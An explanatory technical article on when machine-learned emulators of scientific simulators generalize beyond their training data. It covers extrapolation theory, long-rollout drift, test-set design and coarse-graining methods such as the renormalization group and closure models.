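# When learned scientific emulators generalize beyond their training regime and when they fail

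## What is a learned emulator, and what counts as leaving its training regime?

A learned emulator is a model trained to reproduce the input-output behaviour of a scientific simulator, or of a natural system, with a small fraction of the computation a simulator needs. Simulators are programs that compute the consequences of physical laws, usually by solving differential equations numerically. They can compute how air flows around a car, how a metal slab deforms under a roller, or how the atmosphere responds to more carbon dioxide. King (2026) notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that one detailed run can take hours, days or months, and an automated search for a good design can need thousands of runs. An emulator learns from a limited number of runs and then replaces the simulator for the rest. The reference simulator is the physics-based program that supplies the training runs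 and against which researchers judge the emulator. Much of the literature uses "surrogate" or "metamodel" instead of "emulator", and *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) treats the three words as synonyms. *Emulation of physical processes with Emukit* (2021) describes an emulator as a "model of a model". The simulator is itself an approximation, so an emulator's prediction can be wrong because the emulator departs from the simulator or because the simulator departs from the world.

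How well emulators generalize beyond their training regime matters for safety because prediction is a slow step in much research. When an emulator's fast predictions are accurate, they can replace long simulations or laboratory experiments in work on weapons as well as medicines. Where they are inaccurate, researchers need the slow method again, so emulators can save time, including on harmful projects, only where they stay accurate.

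### Building an emulator

*Emulation strategies for Bayesian inference of regional left ventricle material parameters* (2026) illustrates the procedure. The reference simulator models the mechanics of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, for given values of ten parameters that describe its tissue. The goal is to infer the parameters from a heart's behaviour, using a statistical search that tries a long series of candidate values. Each simulator run takes minutes, which makes the search impractical. The modellers therefore run the simulator once, in advance, at each of a finite set of points spread over the ten-dimensional parameter space, and fit a regression model to the resulting pairs of inputs and outputs. The search then uses the fitted model, which takes milliseconds per evaluation.

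Let S be the simulator and x its inputs. The modeller picks inputs x₁, …, xₙ, computes yᵢ = S(xᵢ) for each, and chooses a family of functions. The emulator Ŝ is the function in that family that minimizes the average squared error |Ŝ(xᵢ) − yᵢ|². The data constrain Ŝ at the sampled points and, if both S and Ŝ are smooth, close to them. Further away, Ŝ depends heavily on the chosen family.

The training regime is the set of ranges and combinations of conditions that the training data cover. A new case is in-distribution if it falls within that regime and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it falls outside. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, describe this with two probability distributions, one for the training inputs and one for the test inputs. Each input variable lies between −1 and 1 in training but may lie anywhere between −ω and ω in testing, with ω greater than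 1. Statisticians also speak of a distribution shift when familiar cases become more or less frequent, which is a milder problem because the training data still cover every case. Leaving the training range does not always ruin a prediction. Adcock and colleagues prove that for certain very smooth functions, the error outside that range still shrinks as the training set grows.

An emulator is used zero-shot when it is applied to new conditions without further training. Fine-tuning continues its training on a small amount of data from those conditions. These data have to come from new simulator runs or measurements, so fine-tuning reduces the savings from using an emulator.

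### Three kinds of emulator

The heart model maps ten input numbers directly to the mechanical response. Much engineering work has this form, because a designer often wants the final stress in a part and doesn't need to know how it developed over time.

Other emulators step a system forward in time. They approximate a simulator P that maps the system's current state, such as a grid of wind speeds, to its state a short time later, so that uₙ₊₁ = P(uₙ). Köhler (2026) describes the standard training method in *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back*. The modeller runs the solver from sampled starting states, cuts the resulting trajectories into pairs of consecutive states, and trains a network f so that f(uₙ) is close to uₙ₊₁. To predict further ahead, the user repeatedly feeds the network's output back in as its next input, producing a long prediction called a rollout.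 *ACE2* (2024) presents an emulator of this kind for the global atmosphere. It advances in six-hour steps, so a ten-year rollout takes about 14,600 steps.

A hybrid keeps a physics solver and puts a learned term inside it. In one common design a solver advances the system on a cheap, coarse grid and a network corrects each result. Another design leaves the known terms of a differential equation alone and learns only the missing one:

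dx/dt = f_known(x) + f_learned(x)

*How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (Schmidt, Benson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of NeuralGCM, a global atmosphere model that works this way. A conventional solver computes the large-scale motion of the air, and a neural network estimates the effects of processes too small for the grid, such as cloud formation. The solver's physics holds under any conditions it was written for, but the neural network still has a training regime, and the solver can produce conditions outside that regime.

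Some emulators learn from observations or from a reanalysis instead of imitating a simulator. A reanalysis is a gridded reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. One version of ACE2 learned from ERA5, the standard reanalysis.

### Four ways out of the training regime, and a fifth problem

*Neural Emulator Superiority* (Koehler and Thuerey, 2025) distinguishes generalization over time, starting states, error metrics and solvers. This scheme suits an emulator of one equation with fixed parameters. For emulators in general, a slightly different division is more useful because it separates failures that need different remedies.

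**A variable goes outside its range.** *HERO* (2026) trained networks on a two-dimensional fluid flow at one viscosity, then ran them without further training at a viscosity one third lower. The loss of accuracy from such a step varies widely. *Physics-informed Neural Operator Learning for Nonlinear Grad-Shafranov Equation* (2025) tested emulators of the magnetic equilibrium of a fusion plasma on plasma shapes beyond the trained ones, and the error of the purely data-fitted model rose 39.8-fold. In *SIMSHIFT*, Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2025) found both large and negligible losses in one benchmark. They split four industrial simulation tasks along the input parameter that experts judged dominant, trained on one part of its range and tested on another. In hot rolling, where a mill squeezes a hot metal slab into sheet, the best model had a normalized error of about 0.02 inside the training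 range and 0.20 outside it, even after an adaptation method had used the new cases' inputs but not their outputs. Without adaptation, the outside error was 0.26. In the design of an electric motor's rotor, the best model's error was 0.044 inside and 0.043 outside. Setinek and colleagues separately measured how far the simulator's outputs moved between the two parts of the range. The difference between the tasks tracks this shift, which was large for hot rolling and small for the motor. How far an input goes beyond its training range is therefore, by itself, a poor predictor of how much the error will grow.

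**Familiar values meet in a new combination.** An emulator's training data may include warm seas and low carbon dioxide, but never together. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, trace a failure of earlier ACE models to this kind of gap. One of those models was trained on simulated climates that had fully adjusted to one, two or four times a recent carbon dioxide level, so in its data the sea was warm whenever carbon dioxide was high. It did well at three times that level, which lay between its training cases. But when carbon dioxide was quadrupled abruptly, with the sea still cool, the emulated atmosphere jumped almost at once to the state of a fully adjusted warm climate and failed to conserve energy on the way. The remedy was to run new simulations in which sea temperature and carbon dioxide varied independently, since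 more data of the old kind would have kept them correlated. The resulting model needed about a quarter fewer training samples than either predecessor.

**The system contains a new component or mechanism.** An emulator trained on air flows without chemical reactions has no data about a flame. But deciding what counts as new is hard, as *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) showed with over 700 tests. In one family of tests, the researchers removed every compound of one chemical element from the training data, then had models predict the formation energies of those compounds (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements). They scored the predictions with R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The best model scored above 0.95 for 85% of the elements. For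 hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen the predictions were poor, with some scores below zero. When Li and colleagues examined how the models represented the materials, they found that most of the supposedly new test cases lay in regions that the training data covered well.

The reason is that most of these models describe an element by properties such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, so an unseen element can fall between familiar ones. A language model that receives only the element's symbol as text isn't given these properties, and it did worst on most of the removal tests. Whether a case is out-of-distribution depends partly on how the emulator encodes its inputs, so people can misjudge it in either direction.

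**The rollout is longer than any in training.** Researchers trained the earlier ACE models on two-step sequences, then ran them for thousands of steps. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) reports that AI weather models beat conventional solvers on standard measures up to about 15 days ahead, but beyond that their predictions frequently blow up or become unrealistically blurry. Length alone does not cause these failures, since emulators built for climate, which typically work with coarser data, are far less prone to them.

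The mechanism of the failure is worth spelling out. *Towards Infinitely Long Neural Simulations* (2026) describes it for a system with finitely many states. Let μᵢ be the fraction of time that the true system spends in state i, Mᵢ the true probabilities of where it goes next, and M̂ᵢ the emulator's version. One-step accuracy is then the sum

Σᵢ μᵢ D(Mᵢ ‖ M̂ᵢ)

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A state that the true system never visits has μᵢ = 0 and adds nothing to the sum, so training puts no pressure on the emulator's behaviour there. During a rollout, small errors push the emulator's own inputs away from the states that the true system visits. Once it reaches a state with no weight in the sum, its next prediction is unconstrained and the next error can be larger. The emulator has left its training regime without any change in outside conditions.

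This drift is different from chaos. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, two nearly identical states grow apart exponentially, so even a perfect emulator with a slightly wrong starting point will eventually stop matching the exact sequence of events. A fair test of a long rollout is whether its statistics remain realistic, such as the size and frequency of storms.

An emulator can be wrong without extrapolating if it accurately matches a simulator that is itself wrong. For example, ERA5's rainfall has sizeable biases against satellite and station measurements because observations do not directly constrain it, and an emulator that reproduced ERA5 rainfall perfectly would reproduce those biases. Schmidt and colleagues make the same point about emulators that replicate climate models. Simulation specialists distinguish verification, which checks whether a program solves its equations correctly,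 from validation, which checks whether those equations are right for the real system. Agreement between an emulator and its reference simulator establishes neither. An emulator can sometimes be closer to the truth than the coarse solver it learned from, as Koehler and Thuerey prove for some simple equations, but nobody can detect this by comparing the emulator with that solver alone.

### Why the usual test set misses all five

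Researchers usually test an emulator by setting aside a random tenth or fifth of the simulator's output, training on the rest, and measuring the error on the held-out part. Because both parts come from the same source, the held-out cases span practically the same ranges, show the same correlations between variables and contain the same components. If the training data are pairs of consecutive states, so are the test data, and neither includes a long rollout of the emulator. The reference answers come from the same simulator, so they contain its errors. The held-out score is a good estimate of the average error over the training distribution, but it does not directly measure the error under other conditions.

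Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, document how much a network's accuracy can drop between held-out data and a new simulation run. They used neural networks to replace the part of a stellar-collapse simulation that computes how neutrinos exchange energy and momentum with matter in each grid cell. They trained the networks on 2.74 million recorded calls to the exact routine. On held-out calls, a network reached an R² of 0.98 for the electron fraction, which describes the composition of the matter, and between 0.87 and 0.94 for the other main quantities. They then tested the network on a second run of the exact simulation, at higher resolution, that was not used in training. R² for the electron fraction was still 0.90 to 0.98, but R² for the change in energy fell to between 0.06 and 0.32. The held-out calls were too easy a test because they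 came from the same continuous run as the training calls, and neighbouring states in one run are nearly duplicates.

A network with the 0.98 score crashed the live simulation within two steps. The immediate cause was specific to the task, because the true energy change per step was far smaller than the network's error. When Thümmler and Kuroda computed the energy from the known equation of state instead of predicting it, the simulation ran for 102 steps before a slower drift ended it. By then its states were 73 times further from the real data than real states are from one another, and its entropies reached 62, while those in the true simulation never exceeded 7.8. Across fourteen networks, held-out error had essentially no correlation with how long the simulation ran once the analysis separated networks trained on narrow and broad sets of cells. Two versions of one network had errors that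 differed by 3%, but their simulations ran for 56 and 397 steps.

These results come from one code and one model star, and small errors matter more in such a tightly coupled system than in most. An emulator that predicts the answer directly, without taking its own output as input, would avoid the drift. But the energy score collapsed even without feedback, and a second run of the same simulator at a different resolution was enough to reveal it.

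Tests that can reveal the five problems have to withhold something on purpose. Setinek and colleagues withheld part of a parameter's range, and Clark and colleagues tested on runs that broke the link between sea temperature and carbon dioxide. For a new component, the experimenter can remove every example that contains it, then check, as Li and colleagues did, that the removed cases lie outside the remaining data. Detecting drift requires running the emulator for as long as its users will. Detecting an error in the reference simulator requires measurements of the real system, and King adds that these must not have been used to tune the simulator.

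## What can a neural network know beyond its training data?

Suppose an emulator Ŝ reproduces its simulator perfectly everywhere inside the training regime. Let g be any function that is zero inside the regime and takes any values outside it. The sum Ŝ + g fits the training data just as well, and there are infinitely many such g. *Discrete Choice Analysis with Machine Learning Capabilities* (2021) explains that inputs outside the training range don't contribute to the training error, so without restrictions on the family of functions, the fitted function's shape there is arbitrary. More runs from inside the regime can't distinguish Ŝ from Ŝ + g, because every g is zero there.

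The choice among the continuations therefore depends on an inductive bias, an assumption built into a model's structure, inputs or training. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, sort the usual assumptions into three groups. A modeller can assume one formula that holds everywhere, such as a straight line; a general property that carries over, such as periodicity; or a known mechanism, such as a physical law. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) shows that the first kind can be enough. If the true function is a weighted sum of a few functions chosen in advance, say 1, x and x², and none of these is a weighted sum of the others on the training range, then the data determine the weights and therefore the function's values everywhere.

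Pfister and Bühlmann assume that a function's derivative is no more extreme outside the data than inside. For the function x² with data from x = 0 to x = 2, the slope ranges from 0 to 4 and the value at x = 2 is 4, so the assumption implies that the value at x = 4 lies between 4 and 12. The true value is 16, because the slope of x² keeps growing past x = 2, which violates the assumption. If the modeller instead makes the assumption about the second derivative, which is 2 everywhere, the same data give upper and lower bounds that are both exactly 16.

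### A bound on the error in a new domain

A tempting alternative is to assume very little and ask only how bad the error could get. The classic result of this kind comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Their setting is a classifier h that labels each input 0 or 1, and its error ε is the share of inputs it labels wrongly. The classifier learns in an old domain and then works in a new one. Apart from a correction for finite samples, the bound is

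ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½ d(old, new) + λ

The first term is the ordinary test error. The second depends on how often two classifiers in the family disagree with each other. This rate can differ between the old domain and the new one, and d is twice the largest difference for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that a single classifier in the family can reach on the two domains. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well on both, so one that does well on the old domain will do poorly on the new one.

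The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves λ. The error of h in the new domain is at most the error of h* there plus the rate at which h and h* disagree there. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate in the old domain by at most ½d. Their disagreement rate in the old domain is at most the sum of their errors there. Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

Because d depends only on inputs, a researcher can estimate it without any correct answers from the new domain, essentially by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. But for an emulator leaving its training regime, the bound is usually useless. If the domains do not overlap and the family is flexible, it contains two classifiers that agree on every old input and disagree on every new one, as with the function g. Then d reaches its maximum of 2, and the bound guarantees only that the error is at most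 100%. Measuring λ also requires correct answers from the new domain, which for an emulator means running the simulator it was supposed to replace.

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, tested four such bounds under easier conditions. Their neural networks classified handwritten digits and X-ray images, on tasks where every new input could also have occurred in training. All four bounds exceeded 1, the largest possible error, and so were uninformative. Some became informative when the researchers used part of the training data to tighten them. Extrapolation, where the new inputs could not have occurred in training, is harder than either task.

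Error bounds for emulators that predict numbers have a similar weakness. Adcock and colleagues note that the standard ones add a penalty for the distance between the training and test distributions. The penalty is about δ√d when a box of d inputs is widened by a fraction δ, and it stays the same however many training runs the modeller adds. In one of their experiments, a network learned a ten-input formula for aircraft wing weight. Its error outside the training box was far smaller than the penalty and kept falling as training data were added.

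Ben-David and colleagues also consider training with a few labelled examples from the new domain. If these get weight α and the old examples get weight 1 − α, the penalty from d and λ shrinks by the factor 1 − α. This is the theoretical argument for fine-tuning, but a high α makes the model depend heavily on a small, noisy sample.

### Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

A bound of this type covers the worst function in the family, but training favors some functions over others. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z). Each unit is a straight line with one bend, so the whole network is a patchwork of flat pieces. Such a network could still bend far outside the data, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove that gradient descent does not produce these bends in an idealized two-layer network that is infinitely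 wide and trained in infinitesimal steps. Along any ray from the origin, the network's slope settles to a constant, and the remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/distance. In their experiments, ordinary networks of various depths and widths also became nearly linear along such rays almost as soon as they left the training range, where a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions.

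A ReLU network trained on x² between 0 and 2 can be as accurate as anyone likes within that range. At x = 2 the function has value 4 and slope 4, so if the network continues along the tangent, it computes 4x − 4. This gives 12 at x = 4, where the true value is 16, and 36 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. The error is (x − 2)², the square of the distance from the data. A real network's line may be somewhat steeper or flatter than the tangent, since the theorem guarantees a constant slope but not its value. Even so, x² eventually outgrows any straight line.

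If the network receives u = x² as its input instead of x, the function to learn becomes "output u", which is a straight line. A network that has learned it extrapolates correctly, giving 16 at x = 4 and 100 at x = 10, apart from any small error in the slope. At x = 10, the input u = 100 is still far outside the training range of 0 to 4. The extrapolation succeeds because the network continues in a straight line anyway, which is correct here.

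Xu and colleagues did the same with gravity. They trained a network to predict the next velocity of each of several bodies from the masses, positions and velocities of all of them. It failed on masses and distances beyond those in training. The acceleration of body u is proportional to

Σ_v m_v (x_v − x_u) / |x_v − x_u|³

and when the researchers computed each term of this sum and supplied it as an input, the error outside the training range dropped sharply. The extra inputs contained no new information, as they follow from the masses and positions that the network already had. They made much less difference inside the training range, where a network can approximate the nonlinear part by itself. So a held-out test would hardly distinguish the two versions.

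Researchers can also build knowledge of a problem into the network's structure. For finding shortest routes through a graph, Xu and colleagues replaced a sum inside the network with a minimum, the operation that the standard algorithm uses, and the network then handled graphs unlike those in training. *Generalizing Abell–Tersoff bond-order potential* (Kohata, 2026) applies the idea to a learned interatomic potential, a model that predicts the energy of a set of atoms and the forces on them from their positions. Starting from an established formula for chemical bonds made the model about as accurate as other potentials within the data and more accurate at unseen pressures and temperatures.

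However, someone has to know which nonlinearity suits the target function. Networks of tanh units, which flatten out at both ends, extrapolated a tanh function well and other functions badly. A two-layer network of squaring units extrapolated a quadratic, but a four-layer one did not, because stacking squaring layers produces higher powers.

Even when the target function is linear, extrapolation depends on the training data. Xu and colleagues prove that their idealized network recovers a linear function everywhere if the training inputs extend in every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors rose sharply when one input variable was constant or took only one sign. Input variables that always change together also leave some directions without data, as sea temperature and carbon dioxide did for the early ACE models.

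### Is every prediction in high dimension an extrapolation?

Scientific emulators often have thousands of inputs. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that models with that many inputs almost always extrapolate, which appears to make the question of whether they can do so moot. The paper defines extrapolation geometrically. The convex hull of a training set is the set of all weighted averages of its points, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A prediction is interpolation if the new point lies inside the hull and extrapolation otherwise.

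In high dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, an older theorem shows that a new point is almost surely outside the hull if there are far fewer than about 2^(d/2)/d training points, which is about 11 trillion at d = 100. Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. They took the 512 numbers that a trained network computes to represent each image and kept 30 of them at random. Only 14% of test images of handwritten digits lay inside the hull of the training images, and for two collections of photographs the share was 1% or less. Networks still classify such images very well, so Balestriero and colleagues concluded that being outside the hull does not indicate that a model will do badly.

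An input can lie outside the convex hull of an emulator's training data without being unusual. One reason is that the data usually occupy a thin, curved part of the space, with few effective dimensions. If the data lie along an arc of a circle, for example, a new point halfway between two neighbours on the arc is ordinary, yet it lies off the straight line that joins them and so outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues show that the difficulty persists even for data along a single curve, if the curve turns through many dimensions. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts this geometry and measures position along the curve instead. He compressed the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of image classifiers and found that eight dimensions, sometimes four, were enough to preserve their accuracy. In those compressed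 coordinates, the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull. More accurate networks also needed fewer dimensions.

Physical systems tend to have few effective dimensions, because symmetries and the fast decay of small-scale detail remove much of their freedom. Even for these systems, whether a test case lies inside the convex hull of the training data is a misleading guide to whether a model will predict it accurately. *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials* (Zeni, Anelli and colleagues, 2021) examined datasets used to train and judge learned interatomic potentials. One had liquid water for training and 54 forms of ice for testing, and another came from simulations of a 13-atom gold cluster at several temperatures. When each atom's surroundings were described by their two main directions of variation, every test case lay inside the hull.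 With 10 to 20 directions almost none did, even for the gold cluster, whose atoms never rearranged. The potentials needed that many directions to reach their best accuracy, so they were most accurate when they were, by this definition, extrapolating. In one dataset a fair number of test cases did stay inside the hull, but these were exact copies of training cases.

The density of training points around the test case did track the error. Zeni and colleagues estimated this density from the distance to a point's nearest training neighbours, in a space with the data's effective dimension, and found that errors on the forces rose as the density fell. Bonnasse-Gahot likewise found closeness to training points a better guide to accuracy than the convex hull. The density values depend on how the atoms are described, and their exact relation to the error differs between systems. Still, the measure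 gives a workable meaning to the phrase "conditions that the training data cover", which can refer to cases with training examples near them in the variables that matter. The convex-hull argument therefore gives no reason to expect accurate predictions for a case without near neighbours, such as x = 10 in the one-dimensional ReLU network example.

### How far a guarantee can reach

Adcock and colleagues, whose September 2026 theorem was discussed in the last section, ask when an emulator can be reliable even without near neighbours in its training data. They assume that the target function is holomorphic, meaning it remains differentiable when its inputs are complex numbers. This is a much stronger condition than ordinary smoothness. A holomorphic function that is zero on an interval is zero wherever it extends, so the assumption rules out the function g from the start of this section. In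 principle, perfect data on a small range then determine the rest of the function.

Real data always contain errors, and extrapolating in one dimension can greatly amplify even small ones. If a polynomial of degree n is trained on the range −1 to 1 and tested on −ω to ω, the amplification can be of order n ζⁿ, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1). With ω = 1.5 and n = 10, ζⁿ alone is about 15,000. Keeping the degree low limits the amplification, but the model then improves much more slowly with more data.

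The theorem avoids most of that cost with a second assumption, that the function is smoother in some variables than in others, so that later variables in the list matter less and less. The training inputs are independent and uniformly distributed, and the test inputs may have any distribution inside the wider test box. With m training runs, the largest error anywhere in that box is, with high probability, at most about

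C (m / log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p) + a term for errors in the data

where p lies between 0 and 1 and a smaller p means faster improvement. At p = ½ the error falls roughly as 1/m. For a box widened equally in every variable, this is the same rate as inside the training range, and only the constant C is worse.

The guarantee covers only modest extrapolation. One of the test functions has 32 inputs and becomes infinite when the first of them reaches −3, so no method could extrapolate to boxes three times as wide. The theorem covers boxes up to 1.34 times as wide, and near that limit the guaranteed improvement becomes arbitrarily slow. The formula guarantees a rate of about 1/m only for boxes up to 4% wider. The guarantee allows more extrapolation in variables that matter little. In the same example, the range of the 32nd input can grow about sevenfold, provided that the earlier inputs widen by less.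 This helps explain why an input's distance outside its range predicts the error so poorly.

In experiments, errors also fell in cases the proof does not cover. The error on the 32-input function still fell with more data at 1.8 times the training width. Ordinary neural networks also kept improving outside the training box, though more slowly than inside it. On a six-input formula for an electronic circuit, the error fell as m^−0.40 inside the box and m^−0.19 in a box 30% wider, so ten times as much data cut it by factors of 2.5 and 1.5, respectively. Adcock and colleagues extend the theorem to operators, which map one whole function to another, such as the initial state of a flow to its later states. The extended theorem can cover inputs with more fine detail than any in training, if the operator is insensitive enough to fine detail. In an experiment, a widely used kind of network was trained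 on smooth initial states of a two-dimensional flow, and its errors on rougher states shrank as the training set grew.

Holomorphy is a strong condition, and a system that switches abruptly from one behaviour to another can violate it. The proof relies on specially constructed networks that practitioners do not use, and the modeller has to know the size of the test box in advance. The theorem does not cover new equations or rollouts longer than those in training. The permitted width also depends on how smooth the simulator is in each variable. Nobody knows this for most simulators, so a user cannot work out where the guarantee for a particular emulator ends.

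## Why do some coarse descriptions hold under new conditions?

Scientists often extrapolate successfully without a theorem to justify it. Someone who watches a drop of dye spread through still water for a minute can estimate one number, the diffusion constant, and then use the diffusion equation to predict how far the dye will have spread after an hour. The equation contains nothing about molecules. It comes from coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed description of a system with one that has fewer variables. Most emulators of physical systems are coarse too. A weather emulator may have one wind speed for a grid cell tens of kilometres wide. Whether such a model holds under new conditions depends largely on how the omitted details behave under those conditions.

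### Removing every second spin

The Ising model is a standard simplified model of a magnet. In one dimension, it is a row of spins, each either +1 or −1, that interact with their two neighbours. The probability of a configuration is proportional to exp(K Σ sᵢsᵢ₊₁), where K is the strength of the interaction divided by the temperature. When K is large, neighbouring spins are likely to have the same value.

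To coarse-grain the chain, remove every second spin. Take three neighbours s₁, s₂ and s₃, and add up the two possible values of the middle one:

e^(K(s₁ + s₃)) + e^(−K(s₁ + s₃)) = 2 cosh K(s₁ + s₃)

This equals 2 cosh 2K if the outer spins agree and 2 if they disagree, so agreement is cosh 2K times as likely. A direct interaction of strength K′ between s₁ and s₃ would make agreement e^(2K′) times as likely. The two match if

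K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K

The remaining spins therefore form another Ising chain, without any approximation, but with a weaker interaction. If K starts at 1, it falls to 0.66 after one round, then to 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. After four rounds only every sixteenth spin is left, and each is almost independent of its neighbours. K shrinks toward zero from any finite starting value, so all these chains look alike at large scales.

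Physicists call this repeated coarse-graining the renormalization group. A parameter is irrelevant if its influence shrinks with each round and relevant if it doesn't. In the chain, K shrinks, but a magnetic field that pushes every spin the same way does not. In two dimensions, removing spins creates new interactions between more distant ones, so the coarse model needs more terms than the original, and a modeller has to decide which to keep.

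### How microscopic parameters lose their influence

*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) calculates how fast this happens in two models. It uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the probabilities of the observations change when the parameters change slightly. Each eigenvector is a combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue measures how sensitive the observations are to that combination. If one eigenvalue is 100 times smaller than another, measuring its combination to the same precision takes about 100 times as much data.

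In the first model, particles start at one point on a line of sites. At every time step a particle stays where it is or hops up to three sites left or right, and seven parameters set the rates of these seven moves. After one step, the share of particles at each site equals one of the parameters, so an observer can measure all seven equally well and the eigenvalues are all the same. As more steps pass before the observation, the eigenvalues spread apart. At long times t they scale roughly as

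λₙ ∝ t² (Dt/N²)^(−n − ½), n = 0, 1, 2, …

where D is the diffusion constant and N = 3 is the longest hop. The eigenvalue with n = 0 belongs to the total number of particles, which can change because the seven rates need not add up to one. The next two belong to the average drift and to D, and the rest to finer features of the particle cloud, such as its asymmetry. The first two eigenvalues grow with time and all the others shrink, the later ones fastest. If the seven rates are equal, D is 4, so after 100 steps each eigenvalue is about 44 times smaller than the one before it. Late observations reveal almost nothing about individual hops, and a forecaster of the late distribution doesn't need to know about them.

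The second model is a two-dimensional Ising magnet with 64 × 64 spins at its critical temperature, where ordered regions of every size appear. Its 13 parameters are a magnetic field and 12 interactions between nearby spins. If the observer sees every spin, two eigenvalues are large and the others are of similar size. Machta and colleagues then thinned out the grid of visible spins in rounds. The two large eigenvalues, which measure the field and the distance from the critical temperature, hardly changed, while the others fell with every round. The parameters that kept their influence are the ones classed as relevant in renormalization group theory.

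Similar compression is possible in models where nobody can carry out the renormalization group. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of how cells respond to a growth factor, with 29 equations and 48 parameters. A systematic reduction produced a model with 6 equations and 12 parameters that fitted the same data and made the same predictions. One of the new parameters combines seven old ones. *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning* (Freeborn, 2024) argues that such reductions and machine learning's methods for compressing data both depend on the assumption that the system has regularities that allow a shorter description.

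These results explain why a model can predict well even when many of its details are wrong, but they also imply limits on what it can predict. According to Transtrum and colleagues, predictions are reliable if they depend on the same combinations of parameters as the data did. Data on the late spread of dye therefore do not support a prediction of its first few molecular steps.

Under new conditions, a coarse equation can keep its form while its constants change. The diffusion equation holds for dye in both water and honey, but the diffusion constant differs between them and changes when the honey warms. An emulator trained at one temperature can encode that temperature's constant in its weights, and the compression results don't imply that the constant will be right at another temperature.

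### Average, memory and noise

Coarse-graining also removes variables that keep moving and acting on the ones that remain, such as small eddies inside a grid cell. The physicists Hazime Mori and Robert Zwanzig worked out the exact equation that the remaining variables obey. Lucarini and Chekroun (2023), in *Theoretical tools for understanding the climate crisis from Hasselmann's program and beyond*, derive a modern version. If u stands for the variables that the coarse model keeps, it has the form

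du/dt = A(u(t)) + ∫₀ᵗ Γ(u(s), t − s) ds + η(t)

The first term, A, is the rate of change of u averaged over the possible states of the hidden variables, given the present u. The integral is a memory term, needed because past values of u affected the hidden variables, which now affect u. The last term, η, depends on the hidden variables' starting state. The coarse model lacks that information, so η looks like random noise even if the full system is deterministic.

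A system with one visible variable u and one hidden variable v shows where the terms come from. Let du/dt = au + bv and dv/dt = cu − γv. Solving the second equation for v and inserting the result in the first gives

du/dt = au(t) + bc ∫₀ᵗ e^(−γ(t − s)) u(s) ds + b e^(−γt) v(0)

The effect of the hidden variable's past decays at the rate γ. If u barely changes during a time 1/γ, the integral is close to u(t)/γ and the last term soon vanishes. The equation then reduces to du/dt = (a + bc/γ)u, which has no memory, and the hidden variable only changes the coefficient of u.

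A modeller can drop the memory term when the hidden variables change much faster than the visible ones. If the hidden variables are chaotic, they keep producing new fluctuations, so some noise remains. Klaus Hasselmann's theory of how fast weather drives slow climate variables relies on this separation of timescales.

Turbulence has no such gap, because its eddies cover a continuous range of sizes. In the standard theory, an eddy half the size of another takes about 63% as long to turn over, so the largest eddies that a grid leaves out are almost as slow as the smallest ones it keeps. Clouds cause the same difficulty in climate models. A single convective cloud may be a few kilometres wide, but clouds also organize into much larger systems. Lucarini and Chekroun note that organized convection in the tropics sets off waves with lengths from 10 km to more than 1,000 km. A cell width of 100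 km in a climate model falls in the middle of that range.

Memory is not always important when there is no scale gap. Lucarini and Chekroun review learned models of forced two-dimensional turbulence that were accurate without memory or noise, although they expect both to become necessary on coarser grids. In a small atmospheric model with bursts of fast waves, the memory term was negligible but the noise was essential.

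### The best possible closure

A closure is the term in a coarse model that stands in for the effect of the unresolved small scales. The coarse state ū of a flow is compatible with many detailed states u, and these need different corrections. Langford and Moser showed in 1999, for turbulence simulations, that the best correction is a conditional average. If G gives the rate of change of a state, the best closure is

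c*(ū) = average of [coarse part of G(u)] over all u with coarse state ū − G(ū)

Training a network to minimize squared error leads it to predict the mean, because the mean is the single guess with the lowest average squared error.

The average correction for a coarse state depends on how often each detailed state occurs, which can change with conditions. Suppose a coarse state includes two detailed states, which need corrections of +3 and −1. If they occur 25% and 75% of the time, the best closure is the weighted average, 0. If new conditions make them equally common, the best closure is 1. A closure trained under the old conditions would still give 0, so it would be wrong even though the physics of each detailed state has not changed.

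In *Coarse Graining with Neural Operators for Simulating Chaotic Systems*, Wang, Bonev and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about what learned closures cannot recover. They assume that the system has a single compact attractor, a bounded set of states that all trajectories approach, and that it is ergodic, so long-run averages don't depend on the starting point.

The theorem's first part concerns ambiguity, which arises because one coarse state generally needs several different corrections. A closure that uses only the coarse state therefore has an error that no larger network can remove. Giving the closure the history of coarse states does not remove the ambiguity either. Adding randomness does not help, because the best closure is an average, which is not random.

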